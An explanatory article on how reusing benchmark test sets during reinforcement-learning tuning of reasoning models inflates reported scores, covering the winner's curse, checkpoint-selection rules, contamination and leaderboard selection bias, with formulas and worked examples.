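# Reusing test sets when tuning reasoning models with reinforcement learning

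## What does it mean to reuse a test set while tuning a reasoning model?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. Much of the published work on RLVR uses competition mathematics because the answers are usually single numbers, which are quick to check.

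Researchers test reasoning models on public sets of problems called benchmarks. A benchmark score can guide decisions during tuning, or it can show how good the finished model is. Reusing a test set means using the same problems for both purposes. If a team keeps one version of its model because it did well on thirty particular problems, the choice partly reflects those problems, so the published score on them will tend to overstate how well the model would do on thirty others.

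The standard defence in machine learning is to split the data in three. The algorithm learns from the training set. People and scripts use the validation set to make choices during development. The test set measures the finished model and plays no part in choosing it. A set's role depends on how it is used, so a file called "test" is a validation set if someone regularly consults it to make these choices.

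### One run, from the first sample to the published number

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), from researchers at Salesforce and the University of Minnesota, compares four rules for branching a solution midway and trains one copy of the model under each rule. One of its starting models is Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. The training problems come from DAPO-Math-17k, a public collection of about 17,000 competition problems with integer answers.

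At each step, the software draws 32 problems, and the model writes 12 solutions to each. A verifier compares each final answer with the known one and assigns a reward, minus a small penalty for excessive length. The software then keeps 16 problems on which some solutions succeeded and others failed, because the algorithm has nothing to compare when all 12 solutions have the same outcome. The update uses the 192 solutions to these problems.

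The update is based on comparing the solutions within each group. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, solution i with reward r_i receives the "advantage"

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose two of eight solutions are right, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens (word fragments) in the right solutions and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. *AIPO* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the full objective, which also clips the update to limit how far one batch can move the model. The Qwen run uses a variant that follows the same principle but omits dividing by the standard deviation and adds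 a term for each branch.

No test score has entered so far. Every 20 steps, though, a script scores the current model on three benchmarks: OlympiadBench (674 problems), Omni-MATH-500 (500) and the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME (30). The run lasts 680 steps, which makes 34 scorings for each branching rule and 136 for all four. For each rule the paper then publishes the scores from the step with the highest three-benchmark average. This is the choice of a checkpoint, normally a saved copy of the model at one step of training. (Some of the paper's other runs saved no copies at all, and their published figures come straight from the log.)

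The same benchmarks shaped other decisions. The scores helped set the length of training, because the team trained each group of models until the average stopped improving appreciably. On another model, OLMo-3-7B, replacing the team's update rule with plain GRPO cut the average from 23.3 to 15.2, and the team kept its own rule throughout. The paper accurately calls all of these evaluations "validation", so the mathematics results have no test set in the strict sense.

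Developers make other choices before the run begins. Microsoft used AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, as fixed "progress indicators" while developing a 14-billion-parameter model, according to its *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025). In the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, the team tried learning rates (the size of each update) between 0.000001 and 0.00002, compared system messages (the standing instructions in the prompt) and adjusted the mix of training data. In the reinforcement learning stage, it kept the checkpoint with the best AIME 2024 score, from step 90.

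Developers also make choices after training, such as the decoding temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each sampled answer. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for nine models and found that accuracy could shift by up to 15 points. They recommend giving each model its own best temperature, which keeps a model from losing merely because it ran at a setting that suited a rival. But anyone who picks the best of eleven temperatures by their AIME 2024 scores and then reports results on AIME 2024 has used the test set for tuning eleven more times.

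Choosing which method to publish can also reuse the test set. If a team tries five reward designs and publishes the one that beat the baseline on AIME, it has selected on AIME, and readers will usually find no record of the other four. This kind of selection is probably the hardest for outsiders to count.

### The benchmarks and how researchers score them

AIME is an exam for strong American high-school students, with 30 problems a year split between two 15-problem tests. A valid answer is an integer from 0 to 999, as *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) specifies for its grader, so lucky guesses are rare. "AMC'23" draws on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, an easier contest. Hochlehnert and colleagues use a version with 40 problems, while *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses one with 83, so "AMC 2023" scores in two papers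 may come from different sets of problems.

MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of the test portion of MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. Liu and colleagues describe it as containing only problems of the highest difficulty, level 5. That looks like a mistake, because *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) uses a level 1 problem from it in one experiment.

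The simplest score is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. One sample per problem gives a crude estimate of it: one extra correct answer is worth 3.3 points on AIME, 2.5 on the 40-problem AMC and 0.2 on MATH-500. Researchers therefore often sample k answers to each problem and report the average accuracy, avg@k. *Residual Advantage* (2026) writes it out for eight samples and N problems:

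avg@8 = 100 × (number of correct answers) / (8N).

Pass@8 instead counts a problem as solved if at least one of the eight answers is right. A problem with two correct answers out of eight therefore counts as a quarter solved under avg@8 but fully solved under pass@8. Liu and colleagues use 16 samples per problem on AIME, because it has so few problems, and 4 on their other benchmarks. Among the open models that Hochlehnert and colleagues catalogue, the number of samples used for an AIME 2024 score ranges from 1 to 64.

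AIME has no official validation split, as Wang and Heckel point out. Its organisers write it to test students, so they have no reason to set aside problems for choosing checkpoints. Older exams may not work as a substitute, because the people who build training sets collect problems from the same competition archives. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* reports that 54 of the 60 AIME problems from 2022 and 2023 appear in DAPO-Math-17k, the training set for its models.

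That team built a validation set instead. It took the 4,500 MATH test problems outside MATH-500, discarded 1,304 that overlapped with the training data or the benchmarks, and sampled 500 of the rest. It then added all 153 problems from four competitions held in 2025. Scoring one checkpoint takes 3,224 answers, with 4 samples for each MATH problem and 8 for each competition problem, compared with 960 for one year of AIME with 32 samples per problem. A proper validation set is therefore feasible, but it takes computing time and effort, so it is easy to see why a team might be tempted to use AIME itself.

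Some teams choose a checkpoint using the same test problems on which they report results. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) picks its best checkpoint on the AIME problems it reports, and cites the Phi-4-reasoning report as a precedent. It also cites Petrenko and colleagues (2026), who chose by mean AIME score because they had no separate validation split. The paper calls its result "not an independently selected test estimate".

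### What papers of late 2026 still use

Researchers still use the old benchmarks. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from November, reports results on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC. Researchers have added newer AIME exams without dropping the older ones. The reference list of *G3PO* (2026), also from November, includes AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, and *Structure Over Scale* (2026) cites the 2025 and 2026 problems. Researchers may also evaluate a single run on these tests many times. In September, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reported peaks that were each the best of about 31 evaluations, and *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) scored eight checkpoints of each run on two years of AIME.

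| Paper | Month (2026) | Mathematics tests | Score it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* | September | AIME 2026, OlympiadBench, Omni-MATH-500 | Best average on these tests |
| *Unlocking the Critic* | September | AIME 2025 and 2026, AMC 2023 | Peak during training, and the average of the last ten evaluations |
| *When Clipping Reverses Correction* | September | AIME 2024 and 2025 | All eight checkpoints |
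| Liu and colleagues | September | AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH-500, LiveMathBench | Checkpoint with the best score on problems held out from the training data |
| *Residual Advantage* | October | MATH-500, two AIME sets | Final checkpoint |
| *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (experiments with a Python tool) | October | AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH-500 | Best of three checkpoints on AIME, and all the matched checkpoints |
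| *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* | October | AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math | Checkpoint with the best score on a purpose-built validation set |
| *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* | November | MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC, Gaokao, Minerva, Olympiad problems | Checkpoint with the best average on validation splits |

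Eight papers cannot show how common each practice is, but they do show that the field has no settled rule, even among teams using nearly the same tests. A team can avoid choosing its checkpoint on the test. Three of the eight select it on other problems, and one takes the checkpoint at the end of training. These teams may still have used the test to choose other settings, such as the learning rate. MATH-500 can no longer distinguish stronger models well. In the Python-tool experiments of *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, three competing methods score between 94.6% and 94.9% on it.

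### The number that a claim of generalization is about

Nobody trains a model in order to solve the thirty problems of AIME 2024, whose answers anyone can look up. When a paper claims that a method improves mathematical reasoning, the relevant quantity is the fresh-data score: the expected score on new problems from the same source as the test set. No one can observe it directly. A benchmark gives an estimate, with two kinds of error:

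reported score = fresh-data score + problem-sampling error + decoding noise.

Decoding noise comes from the random sampling of answers, and it shrinks as k grows. Problem-sampling error depends on which problems are on the test, so sampling more answers per problem doesn't remove it. For example, a model that always solves half of the problems in a large source and never solves the other half has no decoding noise. But its score on 30 problems drawn at random from that source will still vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 9 points (the square root of 0.25/30), whether k is 1 or 64.

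For a model fixed in advance, both errors average out to zero over many possible tests. When someone chooses a model for its high score, the errors no longer average out, because the chosen model is more likely to be one whose score they happened to raise.

"The same source" is an idealisation, because next year's AIME may be harder than this year's. A lower score on next year's test would not by itself prove that this year's score was inflated.

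### Four problems that are easy to confuse

Selection bias, or the winner's curse, is the amount by which the best of several noisy scores overstates the true performance of the option chosen. If a team scores 34 checkpoints on AIME 2026 and publishes the highest score, that score is subject to selection bias, even if the team chose all 34 checkpoints in advance and never changed anything in response to a score.

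In adaptive reuse, later choices depend on earlier results on the same test. For example, a team might notice that its AIME 2024 score rose when the model wrote longer solutions, change the reward to encourage length, and measure the new model on AIME 2024 again. Because each experiment depends on the last result, nobody can list in advance the alternatives the team might have tried, which makes the damage from reuse harder to calculate.

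Contamination means that the training data contains test problems or their answers. For example, DAPO-Math-17k contains 54 of the 60 problems from AIME 2022 and 2023, so those tests are contaminated for any model trained on it.

The fourth problem is that a test can measure something other than the ability people care about. Wang and Heckel found that specialised reasoning models led their base models by an average of 27 points in published scores, but that the lead almost disappeared after every model was briefly trained on the tests' format and questions. They conclude that much of the gap reflected familiarity with the task. Testing on new problems in the same format would not reveal this, because the specialised models would have the same advantage on those problems.

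The Phi-4-reasoning team removed AIME 2024 problems from the training data and then used AIME 2024 to choose a checkpoint. Removing the problems was the right precaution against contamination, but it did not correct for this selection. AIME 2025 appeared after the team had fixed its training data, so contamination could not affect the model's score on it.

Hiding the test set gives the same limited protection. If the organisers keep the problems on their own server and return only scores, the problems cannot leak into anyone's training data. But the scores still depend on those problems. If a developer submits twenty checkpoints, keeps the best, adjusts the learning rate and submits twenty more, part of the final model's score will come from quirks of that particular test, even though the developer has never read it. In the extreme case, a developer can work out the answer key by changing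 one answer per submission and checking whether the score changes.

Whether a team avoids adaptive reuse depends on when it looks at the test score and what it does next. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a test on 78 questions from the November 2024 AMC contests, which appeared after Microsoft's researchers had collected all their training data. They ran the test only after choosing the hyperparameters for their final candidate models. Although the questions were public, the score was still a fair estimate of performance on fresh data. If the team had disliked the score, changed the training and run the same 78 questions again, the questions would have become a validation set.

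## How much does picking the best of many scores overstate the winner?

Suppose a team has K equally good checkpoints. Each measured score equals their shared score on fresh data plus an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The winning checkpoint has the most positive error, so its score is too high on average.

To find the size of this selection bias, consider the highest of the K errors. It stays below a value x only if all K errors do, which happens with probability F(x)^K, where F(x) is the probability that a single error stays below x. On average, the highest error therefore exceeds a single one by the integral of F(x) − F(x)^K over all x. F(x)^K is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the bias is positive as soon as there are two options and any noise at all, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*,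 prove. For normally distributed errors the result is

selection bias = s × g(K),

where g(K) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Equally good options, K | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(K) | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

The bias grows fastest over the first few options. Going from 10 options to 100 adds only about one standard deviation of the noise, s. The bias is also proportional to s, so halving the noise halves the bias for any number of options.

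Longer tests reduce the bias, but slowly. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyzes K running totals that change by one random step at a time, like the total scores of K models working through a test. If the steps are normal with standard deviation σ, problem number i adds σ g(K)(√i − √(i−1)) to the amount by which luck is expected to inflate the highest total. The hundredth problem adds about a twentieth as much as the first. Over N problems, the inflation comes to σ g(K)√N, or σ g(K)/√N per problem, so a team needs four times as many problems to halve the bias.

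### Real differences between the options

Equally good options are the worst case. The winner's error can't be larger than the largest of the K errors, and it is sure to be the largest only if the options are truly tied. For two options whose true scores differ by d, the bias is

s√2 × φ(d / (s√2)),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. That gives 0.56s when d is zero, 0.21s when d is 2s, and 0.06s when d is 3s. A clearly better option usually wins with or without luck, so its win is weak evidence that it was lucky. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report the same pattern from simulations: the expected disappointment falls as the true values move apart.

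*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) splits the winner's lead into a true part and a lucky part when there are many options. Suppose the true scores also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation t. The measured scores then have standard deviation √(t² + s²), and the best one leads the average option by √(t² + s²) × g(K). On average, a fraction t²/(t² + s²) of that lead is real and the rest is luck.

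With four options, t = 2 points and s = 4 points, the winner appears to lead the average option by 4.6 points, of which 0.9 are real and 3.7 are luck. Choosing the highest score still gains 0.9 points over choosing at random, but reporting a gain of 4.6 points would be a mistake.

### Errors that all the options share

Some errors shift every checkpoint's score equally. If the problems on AIME 2024 happen to suit a team's models and raise all 20 scores by six points, the same checkpoint still wins, but its reported score is six points too high. This shared error cancels when the team compares its model with a baseline on the same problems.

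Only the part of the error that differs between options creates selection bias. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, that part has standard deviation s√(1−ρ), and the bias becomes s√(1−ρ) × g(K). A correlation of 0.75 therefore gives half the bias of uncorrelated errors.

Hardware can produce an error of this kind. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Options that a team scores on the same cluster probably share much of this error, but a baseline score copied from someone else's paper does not.

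Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how much it helps to give every option the same questions. They ran the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in eight configurations, which combined two temperatures, prompts with or without worked examples, and answers with or without step-by-step reasoning. They scored each configuration on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and treated the result as its true score. Then they drew small tests from those questions, 20,000 times for each design.

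When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winning score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.09 points on average. The winner's true accuracy was 0.44 points below the best configuration's, so its score overstated its own accuracy by about 3.5 points. When each configuration answered its own set of eight questions, the excess over the best configuration's accuracy rose to 18.87 points. That is a sixfold increase, although using an eighth as many questions would raise s by a factor of only 2.8. Separate questions also let a configuration win because it drew an easier set.

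The paper's theorems give upper limits on the bias that hold even if the errors aren't normal. If V is the sum of the K error variances, the bias is at most √((K−1)/(2K)) × √V for independent errors and (K−1)/K × √V when no two errors are negatively correlated. For 20 options with independent errors of standard deviation s, the first limit is 3.1s, while the bias for normal errors is 1.87s.

These ceilings are guaranteed to hold, but they are poor estimates of the actual excess. In the test with 64 shared questions, the ceiling was 14.86 points, nearly five times the measured excess. The excess can reach the ceiling for independent errors only if the noise variances of the options differ by a factor of about K. In the pools that Viakhirev and colleagues measured, the largest variance was never more than 1.81 times the smallest.

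### Decoding noise and problem-sampling error

Decoding noise and problem-sampling error both contribute to s. Let p_i be a model's chance of solving problem i. With N problems drawn at random and k answers to each,

s² = [variance of p_i between problems + (average of p_i(1 − p_i)) / k] / N.

The first term is problem-sampling error, which doesn't depend on k, and the second is decoding noise. Adding problems shrinks both.

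Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured decoding noise and problem-sampling noise in the score difference between pairs of models, which is what matters when choosing between them. Decoding noise was usually larger. For pairs of different finished models on MATH-500, problem-sampling noise was typically less than half the size of decoding noise. For two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, it was about a sixth the size of decoding noise on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Similar models tend to find the same problems hard, so most of their problem-sampling error is shared and cancels when their scores are compared.

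Averaging can therefore reveal differences that are hard to detect in single runs. The gap between the two training runs was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 when Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints.

A steady training curve can still mislead, because every score on it comes from the same problems and the error from sampling those problems doesn't make the curve fluctuate. If one run's curve stays a point above another's for hundreds of steps, the team can conclude that the run is better on these problems, but the curve can't show whether it would be better on others.

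### Twenty checkpoints on AIME 2024

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, ten times on AIME 2024. Its scores averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. All ten runs used the same 30 problems, so this spread comes from randomness in decoding and doesn't include error from the sampling of problems. Across nine models with 20 runs each, they found that scores on this exam varied by up to 15 points, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

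Suppose a reinforcement learning run starts from this model and produces 20 checkpoints, none of them any better. If the team runs each checkpoint once and publishes the best score, decoding noise alone adds 4.8 × 1.87, or about 9 points, so a 28.7% model appears to score nearly 38%. DeepScaleR, the best of the nine models that Hochlehnert and colleagues list as trained from R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning, averaged 37.0% over ten runs. Noise alone could therefore produce an apparent gain as large as DeepScaleR's measured gain. If the team averages 16 runs per checkpoint, the noise falls to 4.8/√16 = 1.2 points and the bias to about 2.2.

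That calculation leaves out problem-sampling error. At 28.7% accuracy with one answer per problem, the total standard deviation of the score on 30 randomly drawn problems is √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30), or 8.3 points. Subtracting the decoding variance leaves a problem-sampling error of about 6.7 points, larger than the decoding noise.

Checkpoints from one run will share most of those 6.7 points, and the shared part can't affect which one wins. The rest comes from these 30 problems happening to suit some checkpoints better than others. The measurements on R1-Distill-1.5B don't show how large this part is, so the table below uses the ratios Wang found on other benchmarks. A sixth of the decoding noise is 0.8 points, and half of it is 2.4 points. Each entry is the selection bias, in points, for the best of 20 equally good checkpoints.

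| Assumed problem-sampling error that differs between checkpoints | 1 run each | 16 runs each | 64 runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 0.8 points | 9.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 2.4 points | 10.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The assumption hardly matters with one run each, because decoding noise dominates, but it matters a great deal with 64 runs. In the last row, going from 16 runs to 64 takes four times as much computing and removes only 0.4 points of bias.

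A team can also remove the decoding luck by running the winner again and reporting only the new runs, but this doesn't remove the luck in which problems the test set contains. In practice, the bias should usually be lower than these figures because real checkpoints differ in quality and neighbouring ones resemble each other.

### True and lucky gains in self-improvement loops

Hu and Tang tested their split on loops in which a model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, a small Qwen model reads its current instruction and four examples of its failures, then writes four new versions. The loop scores them on a selection set of n questions, the same ones in every round, and adopts the best if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 held-out questions to compare the apparent gain with the real one.

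In exploratory runs, most rewrites proposed after the first round were worse than the instruction they were meant to replace. Only 4% to 39% improved on it, depending on the setting. With 16 questions used for selection, the highest-scoring rewrite's real lead over the others in its round was 1% to 51% of its measured lead.

The main study followed a plan fixed in advance and covered four combinations of model and task, with eight random seeds each. The loop's final score on its own selection questions exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when there were 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points when there were 256. On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' queries, the reported gain with 16 questions was 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −0.6 points (standard error 0.7).

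Using more selection questions sometimes produced better models too. On TREC, a question-classification task, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's real gain was 13.7 points with 16 selection questions and 24.2 with 256. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points, so there was little improvement to lose to noisy selection, and the larger set made no clear difference.

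In the first round, the formula for a single choice was accurate on average. With 16 questions, it predicted that the scores of adopted instructions would be overstated by an average of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1, although individual settings were off by several points. In later rounds, when the current instruction had already won on the same questions, the formula predicted an overstatement of 9.7 points, but the observed figure was only 5.2. A likely reason is that a new instruction has to beat an already inflated score. Each later step then adds less bias, but the bias from earlier steps remains. After 11 to 20 rounds, the total overstatement was about 13.6 points with 16 questions and 1.7 with 256.

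Selection bias can arise even with a single candidate, if the loop keeps only apparent improvements. Suppose a rewrite truly lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the noise. It passes only when noise raises its score by more than that, and the scores of rewrites that pass are too high by an average of 1.53 standard deviations. The same arithmetic applies to a research team that tries one method and publishes only if it beats the baseline.

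Hu and Tang found similar overstatement in GEPA, an established tool for improving prompts. With 16 validation questions, the gain estimated from the validation score was 38.8 points on TREC, but the real gain was 19.2. On GSM8K, the estimated gain was 6.2 points, but the program was actually 0.9 points worse.

Scoring each loop's first and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in its reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points.

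### The top of a public leaderboard

Readers of a leaderboard also pick the best of many scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that this selection inflated the top score on SWE-bench Verified by 0.9 points. The leaderboard snapshot they analysed had 173 entries, with two systems tied for first place at 79.2%, so the corrected score is 78.3%.

Their method, RULER, draws 268 tasks at random from the 500, with replacement, ranks all the entries again on that sample, and records how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on all 500. It averages this excess over 5,000 such samples, then multiplies by √(268/500) because scores on a smaller test are noisier. The sample is smaller than the benchmark because the usual justification for drawing a full 500 tasks does not hold when entries are nearly tied.

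The correction is much smaller than the basic formula gives. A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so 173 equally good entries with independent errors would produce a bias of nearly 5 points. But most of the 173 are clearly worse than the leaders, and entries close in ability tend to solve the same tasks. RULER accounts for both facts by estimating the bias from the actual table of successes and failures.

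Even a correction of 0.9 points exceeds the typical margin of a new record. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the correction. Those seven systems may well have been better than the previous leaders, but such small increases are weak evidence of it. RULER places 13 entries in a leading group whose order the benchmark can't determine.

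Xu and colleagues checked the method by choosing a winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error for first place from 2.38 points to 0.73. The largest corrections were 3.9 points for the instruction-following part of LiveBench and 3.1 for the airline part of Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents. Both parts have only 50 tasks.

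RULER corrects for choosing among the entries on the leaderboard. It cannot correct for versions that a developer tried but never published, which add their own selection bias.

### Privately tested models on Chatbot Arena

On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which one model's chance of beating another depends on the difference between their scores. Singh and colleagues, many of them at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, studied which models developers tested there before release. They sampled 5,864 match-ups between January and March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves.

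The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. A developer could test many variants and publish only the score of the one it released. In the researchers' simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points higher than a single submission, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants.

They also tried it on the real leaderboard. Two copies of the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

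Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, disputed the size of the effect. It objected that the original plot came from normal distributions with an arbitrary variance. In its own simulation, the best of 50 variants gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes. Arena also said that the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B had overlapping confidence intervals, and that its public policy let any developer test as many variants as capacity allowed. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, adds that the original simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

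The selection formula explains much of this disagreement. The intervals around the two identical copies were about ±21 points. If they are 95% intervals, the standard deviation s is about 11 points, and two copies of one model should differ by about 12 points on average, so noise could easily produce the observed gap of 17. With the same noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 21 points from luck. For luck alone to produce a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, s would have to be 27 points, so more than half of that gain would have to come from real differences between the variants. Arena is right about that, but its own figure of 11 points applies to scores with less noise than those in Cohere's experiment.

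Arena also argued that the bias fades because visitors keep voting after a model's release. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena promised to mark the model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. If a lucky score rests on 2,000 votes and every vote counts equally, another 2,000 would halve the bias, but removing nine-tenths of it would take 18,000 new votes. Fresh data arrives far more slowly in competition mathematics, where the AIME supplies 30 new problems a year.

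## What happens when the checkpoint is chosen on the test set?

A reinforcement learning run produces a series of models, and the team has to choose which one to publish. Teams use at least six rules for this, which differ in how much the test set can influence the choice.

| Rule | Scores that decide | How the test set can influence the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | None | Only if test scores helped decide when to stop |
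| Fixed step, the same for every method | None | Only if the team picked the step after seeing test scores |
| Best training reward | Rewards on the training problems | Not at all, if the training data contains no test problems |
| Best validation score | Scores on separate problems | Not at all, if the two sets share no problems |
| Best average over the test benchmarks | Test scores | Directly, through one choice |
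| Separate best checkpoint for each benchmark | Test scores | Directly, through one choice per benchmark |

A team that always reports its last checkpoint can still select on the test set through its choice of when to end the run. If it watches its AIME curve and stops once the curve flattens, the test scores have influenced which model it reports. This probably inflates the score less than picking the highest-scoring checkpoint does, because the team can't go back to an earlier peak.

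Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward doesn't inflate the test score, but it may select a poor model, because a model can earn more reward on the kind of problem it is trained on without getting better at others.

### A separate best checkpoint for each benchmark

Suppose a model scores 20% on AIME and 76% on MATH-500 at step 200, then 15% and 80% at step 400. The averages are 48% and 47.5%, so a team that picks the checkpoint with the best average publishes the scores from step 200. A team that picks the best checkpoint for each benchmark separately publishes 20% and 80%, an average of 50%.

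No checkpoint in the run achieves that average. Anyone who uses one must give up either 5 points on AIME or 4 on MATH-500, though a reader will naturally assume that the two scores describe one model. The rule therefore hides cases in which further training improves one skill at the expense of another.

Separate selection can never report a lower average than selection on the average. If S_cb is the score of checkpoint c on benchmark b, and there are B benchmarks, then

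(1/B) Σ_b max_c S_cb ≥ max_c (1/B) Σ_b S_cb.

This holds because the best score on each benchmark is at least as high as the score of whichever checkpoint has the best average.

Choosing a separate checkpoint for each benchmark also benefits more from luck than choosing one checkpoint by its average score. Suppose K checkpoints are equally good and every benchmark score has independent noise with standard deviation s. Averaging over B benchmarks reduces the noise to s/√B, so by the winner's curse formula, choosing one checkpoint biases the average upward by s × g(K)/√B. Choosing separately biases it by the full s × g(K). With 20 checkpoints, three benchmarks and s = 2 points, the bias is 2.2 points for one checkpoint and 3.7 points for separate ones. With six benchmarks, the bias for one checkpoint would fall to 1.5 points, and the bias for separate ones would not change.

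### Twenty-four training runs under three rules

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* gives a rare measurement of how much the rule for choosing a checkpoint matters. The paper has four rules for where to branch a solution. Two are baselines, which branch at the midpoint or where the model is least certain of its next words (the "entropy" rule). The other two are new and branch where the model's expected answer changes most. PROBE-JS detects the change by repeatedly asking the model for its answer, and LENS-SHIFT detects it from the model's internal activations.

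The team trained three models with each of four branching rules, once on mathematics and once on programming, for a total of 24 runs. The published results use the checkpoint with the best average score across benchmarks. The team recomputed them using the best checkpoint for each benchmark, and again using the checkpoint at a fixed training step.

Separate selection raised the average score by 0.52 points over best-average selection. Compared with the fixed step, it raised the baselines by 1.98 points and the new methods by 1.71. Half of the runs are baselines, so the mean gain over a fixed step is about 1.85 points, which leaves about 1.3 for best-average selection. (The paper's wording is ambiguous. If 1.98 and 1.71 are instead the gains from best-average selection, separate selection gained about 2.4 points in total.)

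Some of this gain may be real, since a model can peak and then deteriorate, leaving an earlier checkpoint better than the one at the fixed step. The recomputation can't separate real differences from luck, because every score in it comes from the same problems.

Testing the chosen models on new problems would help, but many of those models may no longer exist. The mathematics runs on two of the three models saved no checkpoints. The runs on the third, Qwen3-4B, saved one every 100 steps, but the published scores come from steps 620, 660, 680 and 680, none of them a multiple of 100.

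The paper concludes that its methods' advantage did not come from selecting the peak checkpoint, since doing so helped the baselines slightly more. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, and one of the new methods also has the best mathematics average for each of the three models under all three selection rules. But the defence works only because every run received the same treatment. A team that selected its own model on the best test average and copied a rival's last-checkpoint score from another paper could gain a point or so from the mismatch. The paper observes that most others don't specify their rule, so readers often can't check for this.

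Smaller differences between methods disappeared at the fixed step. On mathematics with the model OLMo-3-7B, PROBE-JS led LENS-SHIFT by 23.3% to 22.2% under best-average selection, but both scored 21.2% at the fixed step. At these accuracies, decoding noise in the three-benchmark average has a standard deviation of up to about 1 point. For the difference between two such averages, the standard deviation is up to about 1.4 points, which is larger than the 1.1-point lead.

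All four methods scored within 0.8 points of each other on programming with Qwen3-4B. PROBE-JS led in the published table, but the entropy baseline led at the fixed step. Second place also changed in two other groups of runs.

The limit on training steps also affected the size of PROBE-JS's lead. On programming with OLMo-3-7B, the team allowed up to 520 steps, and PROBE-JS scored 34.9%, 3.4 points ahead of the next method. With a limit of 440 steps, it led by 1.6 points (33.1% to 31.5%), about half as much.

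### A test-set rule that changed nothing

Selecting the checkpoint on the test set doesn't always inflate the result. *DyJR* (2026) presents a training method that uses recent correct solutions to keep a model from settling on a single approach. The paper used no separate validation set. Every 80 steps, it scored the model on the same six mathematics benchmarks that it reports, and it selected the checkpoint with the highest average.

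That checkpoint was the final one, from step 240, for every method and run in the main comparison, so always using the last checkpoint would have given the same scores as those published.

In the main comparison on the 4-billion-parameter model, the final checkpoint scored best of three in all 14 runs. If the three checkpoints had been equally good, the chance of this would have been about one in five million, so the models were evidently still improving when training stopped. The scores were also unusually precise, because 256 answers were sampled per problem on five of the benchmarks.

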